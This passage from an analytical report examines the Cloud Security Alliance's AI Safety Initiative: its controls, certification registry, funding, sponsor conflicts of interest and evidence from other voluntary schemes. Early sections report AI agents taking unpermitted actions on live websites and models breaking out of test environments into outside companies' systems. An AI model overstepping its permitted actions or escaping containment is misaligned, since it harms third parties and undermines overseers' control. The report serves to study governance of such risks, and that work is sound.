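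AICM controls could have addressed the conditions Claude was working in. An organisation that strictly applied the objectives on sandboxing, agent boundaries and human supervision might have let Claude practise only on copies of websites and required a person to approve any action on a live one. Independent monitoring might have caught the first mistake before Claude repeated it. Anthropic's view gives this approach some support. The PyTorchKR summary says the company thought clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. But Anthropic also pointed out that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on alignment training and automated filters.

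The Forum's agreement covers flaws in how models work and dangerous forms of autonomy, so Anthropic could have used it to warn the other five members, who could then have searched their own records for similar behaviour. Nothing public shows whether it did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that near-misses and minor incidents generally belong in voluntary channels of this kind, because a broad duty to report them could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The October cases had little impact, so they look like good candidates for these channels. Even a prompt warning would have come after the first incident, though, and the agreement doesn't entitle the owners of the affected websites to one.

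A government institute could have tested Claude's behaviour directly by giving it a task it could not complete within the rules, then recording whether it stopped, asked for help or looked for a way round them. But an institute that sees a model shortly before release may be too late to prevent trouble during the developer's internal use. Under CAISI's stated priorities, an unwanted web form is also less pressing than help with a cyberattack. The problem can also occur during outside testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) notes that the British institute had reported an incident in its own testing of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most powerful models.

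### CSA's industrial accidents

CSA had responded to more serious incidents that summer. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered real-world systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. CSA's *Four AI Escapes* (2026) treated the events at both companies as failures in the governance of testing.

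In *Downwind of the Labs*, CSA's chief analyst Rich Mogull (2026) compared the incidents to industrial accidents. When a large cloud service fails, the companies that suffer most directly have at least chosen to use it and signed a contract. Hugging Face had not agreed to bear the risks of OpenAI's tests, so Mogull likened it to a town downwind of a chemical plant. He argued that governments regulate such plants because the consequences of an accident spread beyond the site. He expected governments to regulate AI developers too if the incidents continued and the developers could not demonstrate control.

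Mogull said companies that use agents should think like plant operators, because their agents could also harm suppliers, partners and strangers. He recommended isolating each agent as if it were hostile, monitoring it without relying on its own logs, and having an off switch that works even if the agent does not respond to commands. He also said incident plans should cover damage outside the company.

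This responsibility is much broader than protecting a company's own data. The safeguards are familiar security measures, but their purpose here is to protect people outside the system, which makes them safety measures by the test Qi and colleagues proposed. The comparison with a chemical is limited because a chemical does not look for a way past its safeguards, as an agent might. Mogull's advice to treat the agent as hostile accounts for this difference, but it leaves the agent's training to the developer.

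### The dispute over the label

People who thought the names mattered criticized the British and American renamings. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, was disappointed by the British change. Its associate director, Michael Birtwhistle, saw a pivot from "safety" towards "national security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. AI Now, a research institute that studies the AI industry, objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and warned that frontier models could themselves create security risks in military use. Carvao argued that how an institution is described reflects how its purpose is understood.

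These critics were writing about governments, but a similar argument applies to CSA. Calling enterprise security "AI safety" can mislead buyers and the public. A purchasing manager might assume that a supplier whose staff hold a Trusted AI Safety Expert certificate has tested its product for dangerous behaviour. A legislator who hears that five leading AI companies support an AI Safety Initiative might conclude that industry is already dealing with catastrophic risk through it.

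The reply is that companies using AI need practical help, and that other bodies are better placed to deal with frontier risk. Mogull's warning about agents supports the first point. Every organisation that gives an agent passwords and network access creates risks for others, and few of those organisations could design their own controls from research papers. The Forum and the institutes concentrate on the most advanced models and the most serious threats. An AI X-ray reader that makes more mistakes with some patients than others is outside the Forum's main focus, and the British institute has said that it will not focus on bias. CSA's guidance at least includes bias testing, so it covers some ordinary safety problems that the other bodies leave aside.

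That is a good defence of the work, but a weaker defence of the name. A division of labour helps buyers only if they can tell which body examined which risk, and much of the evidence on frontier models is confidential. The British government renamed its institute when it decided that the institute was mainly about security. CSA still uses "safety" in the names of the initiative and its professional certificate. It could keep both names and reduce the confusion by stating on each certificate which harms the assessment covered and whether anyone tested the model's behaviour.

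## What voluntary, industry-led work means for influence and independence

No law requires a company to adopt CSA's AI Controls Matrix (AICM) or to enter the STAR for AI registry. CSA can refuse a badge, but it cannot fine anyone or keep a product off the market. The scheme's influence depends entirely on how much weight customers, insurers and governments give it. CSA also depends on companies for most of its income, including some that sell products in the fields its guidance covers.

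### How a voluntary standard gains force

Before a bank buys a customer-service chatbot, its security team usually sends the supplier a questionnaire asking how it protects data, who can change the model and what happens when it fails. A supplier with hundreds of business customers may receive hundreds of these questionnaires, all worded differently. Zendesk, a customer-service software company with a Level 2 listing, tells customers that a public listing reduces the purchasing delays that custom questionnaires often cause.

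Zendesk also says that its controls meet "recognized, rigorous standards". That is a generous description of the first version of Level 2, which did not require an outside auditor to check individual safeguards.

A bank can make a listing a condition of purchase, or write particular AICM safeguards into the contract. The supplier would then owe the bank those safeguards, and the bank could sue or leave if they lapsed. The Cloud Security Alliance encourages buyers to use the listings when they choose and onboard suppliers.

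A government could do the same to a whole market with a procurement rule. In the United States, cloud providers generally need authorisation under the government's own FedRAMP programme before federal agencies can use them. CSA names regulators as an audience for STAR for AI, but its description of the programme mentions no government that requires a listing or accepts one in place of its own checks.

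Insurers have their own reason to care whether safeguards work, because they pay when safeguards fail. They might charge certified companies less or refuse to cover uncertified ones. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that companies could add AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, to their registry entries. AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification to insurance.

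CSA's mappings to laws and other standards make it easier to join, but CSA made the mappings itself, and regulators are free to disagree with them.

### Adoption so far

CSA's older registry for cloud services took years to grow. *CSA Security Trust Assurance and Risk (STAR) Registry Reaches Significant Milestone* announced the registry's thousandth entry in 2020, and CSA reported 1,500 the following year. In spring 2026, CSA's *AI Safety Initiative* web page reported more than 3,400 assessments of cloud providers. That figure probably dates from before STAR for AI opened in October 2025, because the page still called the AI certification "forthcoming".

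Public announcements suggest that the AI side is much smaller. In May 2026 Security Boulevard named four entrants: Anthropic, Microsoft, Zendesk and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. Only Microsoft and Zendesk had reached Level 2. Neither Security Boulevard nor the initiative's page gives a count of AI listings by level. Amazon, Google and OpenAI, which helped to launch the initiative, were not among the four, though they may have joined since.

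A registry listing can also mean several things. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) displays an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which shows that Anthropic has a system for managing AI. According to the Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program*, companies can show certificates from other bodies beside their STAR results. A buyer therefore has to check whether a company has answered the AICM questionnaire.

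### Legal standing under the EU AI Act

The EU can give technical standards a force close to law. The European Commission asks Europe's recognised standards bodies to write them, then publishes a reference to each one in the EU's Official Journal. If a company follows such a harmonised standard, regulators presume that its high-risk AI system meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity").

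The AICM comes from a private association outside this process, so it gives no such presumption. Suppose a developer sells an AI X-ray reader and has good records for GRC-15, the AICM objective on human supervision. It could offer those records to a regulator as evidence, but it would still have to show that they satisfy the AI Act's human oversight requirements. A developer that had followed a harmonised standard on human oversight would be in a much stronger position.

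Companies now need either kind of evidence less urgently, because the high-risk duties in the EU AI Act have been postponed to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The delay also gives buyers more time to get used to relying on private schemes before the legal duties begin.

### Who pays CSA

ProPublica's *Cloud Security Alliance* classifies CSA as a business league, a non-profit that exists to improve business conditions. CSA has the same tax status as the Frontier Model Forum. Between 2011 and 2023, CSA reported charitable contributions only in 2018, when it received $213,805.

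The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) took in $8.81 million in 2024, according to the tax filing reproduced in Siviq's *Cloud Security Alliance*. CSA's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2021) provides a comparison with 2020.

| Source of income | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Membership | $2.47m | $4.52m |
| Events and their sponsors | $0.62m | $2.42m |
| Certificates and training | $1.47m | $1.73m |
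| Research | $0.96m | $0.08m |
| **Total, including minor items** | **$5.54m** | **$8.81m** |

The 2024 figure for certificates and training includes $0.83 million in "direct platform" purchases, which CSA counted with its certificate programme. Membership and events together rose from 56 to 79 percent of revenue. The pandemic probably reduced event income in 2020, so the increase may look larger than it was.

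CSA's research earned $76,740 in 2024. CSA put the cost of that research at $3.85 million, but this figure appears to include all of CSA's general overheads. Without them, the cost was about $1.3 million. Members, sponsors and students pay for most of the research that CSA gives away.

An ordinary member has little financial leverage. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Unlock Strategic Benefits with CSA Corporate Membership*, the basic fee is $10,000 a year, or about 0.1 percent of CSA's revenue. CSA could easily afford to lose one member that disliked a paper, but not a large group of them, and security vendors all gain if customers conclude that AI requires more security software.

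CSA has limited room to absorb such a loss. In 2024 it spent $692,000 more than it earned, and its liabilities exceeded its assets by $1.65 million. Much of what it owed was deferred revenue, meaning services customers had paid for but not yet received. That makes its position less alarming than it looks, but CSA still needs its members to renew.

### What the fees buy

The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Corporate Membership Agreement* (2026) offers one version of membership for $9,000 a year. The benefits include joining working groups, "a seat where the standards get set", and seeing some research before publication. Members can also apply to become STAR auditors. Only members can hold that status, so the outside firms that check companies for CSA are also its paying members.

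A buyer could easily mistake one benefit of Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) membership, the Trusted Cloud Provider seal, for an audit result. CSA's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* (2014) says that companies with the seal "demonstrate a commitment to organizational security" by belonging to CSA, volunteering regularly and employing at least one person with CSA's cloud security certificate. Under a payment plan described by the CSAI Foundation, the seal becomes available after the second quarterly payment, or from the fourth month.

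The initiative sells more prominent roles through its ambassador programme. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Become an AI Safety Ambassador*, companies in the top tier get:

- a seat on the initiative's Corporate Member Leadership Council;
- speaking opportunities at selected CSA events;
- their logo and a description of their business in CSA's AI research publications;
- promotion of blog posts and videos that they produce themselves.

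CSA advertises "Influence on Standards" as a reason to join, and its *CSA AI Corporate Membership Overview* (2025) also offers companies a chance to influence AI safety initiatives. This may be ordinary sales language for a trade association, where members expect a say, but it is harder to reconcile with the public-interest role that CSA claims for its AI work.

### Who has a seat

In spring 2026 the initiative's Executive Leadership Council had 12 members, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Six worked for the five companies that helped launch the initiative: two for Google, and one each for Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others included an official from CISA, a representative of the non-profit Center for Internet Security, and the chair, Caleb Sima. CSA listed no member as representing a university.

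The council leads the initiative's "strategic direction", and the Corporate Member Leadership Council helps shape strategy and oversees its AI activities. A separate council of non-profit organisations also has an oversight role. In describing the three councils, CSA does not list approving individual papers among their roles or specify who has the final say on a publication.

The CSAI Foundation has its own Executive Advisory Committee. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* describes the committee as drawn from frontier AI labs, cloud providers, government and independent experts, but does not name its members. Committee members may join the group that writes and tests the Catastrophic Risk Annex's controls, so an AI developer could help set the requirements for an audit of its own models. The developer would bring knowledge that few outsiders have, but would also have a reason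 to prefer tests it can pass.

Nine of CSA's ten voting directors counted as independent in the 2024 filing. On a US tax return, this mainly means the organisation does not employ them or do significant business with them. They can still work in the industry. Paul Kurtz, for example, was a director that year, and CSA lists him as chief cybersecurity adviser at the software company Splunk.

Three of the ten also sat on the board of CSA's charitable AI foundation. CSA and the foundation keep separate accounts and divide the cost of shared staff according to a time study. The foundation's tax returns should eventually show how much it receives in gifts.

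### Sponsors with an interest in the subject

A conflict of interest exists when a sponsor would gain from a particular conclusion. Showing that the sponsor influenced the work takes further evidence, such as a draft that changed at its request or a requirement that only its product could meet.

Rubrik is a clear case of the first. It sells software for protecting and recovering data, and it is lead benefactor of the foundation's AI Resilience Center of Excellence, which works on the same subject. The CSAI Foundation says the centre is also a stakeholder in the annex. Rubrik could gain customers if the annex required companies to be able to undo an agent's actions. Such a requirement might also be sensible, so its inclusion would not prove that Rubrik had put it there.

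Qualys, a Vanguard member of the foundation, sells tools for finding and fixing software flaws. CSA's paper *The VulnOps Operating Model* argues that scheduled assessments and monthly patching are increasingly inadequate as AI speeds up the work. That conclusion suits companies that sell continuous scanning, but it is also plausible, because attackers can use AI to find flaws between scheduled scans. To judge whether commercial interests biased the conclusion, a reader would need to see the evidence behind the paper and the comments on its drafts.

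The Cloud Security Alliance announced the Vanguard members in August 2026 without stating what they pay or receive. Zscaler sells "zero trust" security, which checks every request instead of trusting users or devices inside a network. One of its executives said the company was bringing that perspective to the development of standards for AI agents.

Coefficient Giving has no security product to sell. It supported both the launch of the foundation and the annex. The foundation says the annex's funding underwrites "independent, non-commercial research". But a grant can influence which subjects an organisation studies. CSA's first project on catastrophic risk began with Coefficient Giving's support, so the funder may well have changed CSA's agenda without changing the wording of the controls.

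The best-documented influence on content came from Vanta, a corporate member that sells compliance software. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) announced that Vanta had contributed AARM, a specification for controlling what AI agents do while they run. AARM's founder, Herman Errico, stayed in charge as chair of the working group. AARM is now one of the outside designations companies can display in the STAR registry, part of CSA's assurance programme. CSA disclosed the arrangement, and nothing public suggests that AARM favours Vanta's products. Other vendors may find a shared specification more useful than one that Vanta controls.

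### CSA's safeguards

CSA has several protections against control by any one sponsor. Volunteers do much of the drafting, and CSA opens drafts to peer review before publication. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Working Group*, participants come from industry, government, universities and civil society. The group's co-chairs include a security officer at Albertsons, a grocery company that is more likely to buy AI security products than to sell them, and Ken Huang, whose company offers training and consulting on the security of generative AI.

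Free publication lets critics read the guidance and competitors challenge it, although CSA charges for some licences to use the AICM. Directors must acknowledge a conflict-of-interest policy every year. CSA also promises vendor-neutral research, which should stop a paper from favouring one brand. That promise is less useful when the same advice would benefit a whole industry. Open review can also favour vendors, because they can pay staff to comment on drafts and small customers and the public mostly cannot.

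CSA could make these protections easier to check by publishing the comments on each draft, each commenter's employer, and the resulting changes. It could also name the person who approved the final text.

### Evidence from other voluntary schemes

The US chemical industry began its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety performance. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used government data on toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 facilities from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

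In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same researchers found that membership reduced accidents by about 69 percent. One plausible explanation is that accidents damage the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms its neighbours.

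If AI companies behave similarly, CSA's scheme should work better for data breaches, which hurt the company that suffers them, than for the disasters covered by the annex. The comparison with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme applies most directly to Level 1 and the AI Trustworthy Pledge. The programme did not require outside certification in the years these studies covered, so the studies cannot show how well Level 2 works.

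The more recent *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments, based on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

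A zero could mean that a company did nothing or that it kept its security measures secret. An auditor with access to confidential records can tell the difference, which gives Level 2 an advantage. The study's main lesson for CSA is that a signed promise is weak evidence, even from companies under close public scrutiny.

Outside auditors can also give false reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the plants cut their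 pollution.

STAR companies also choose their auditors, from a list of CSA-approved firms. These firms have reputations to protect, and many answer to accreditation bodies, so they may be stricter than the auditors in Gujarat. But judging whether human supervision is adequate leaves more room for leniency than measuring smoke from a chimney.

No published study seems to have tested whether companies in the STAR registry suffer fewer breaches than similar companies outside it. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because careful companies may be more likely to join. CSA could learn more by sending a second auditor, at its own expense, to a random sample of Level 2 companies and publishing how often the two auditors disagreed.
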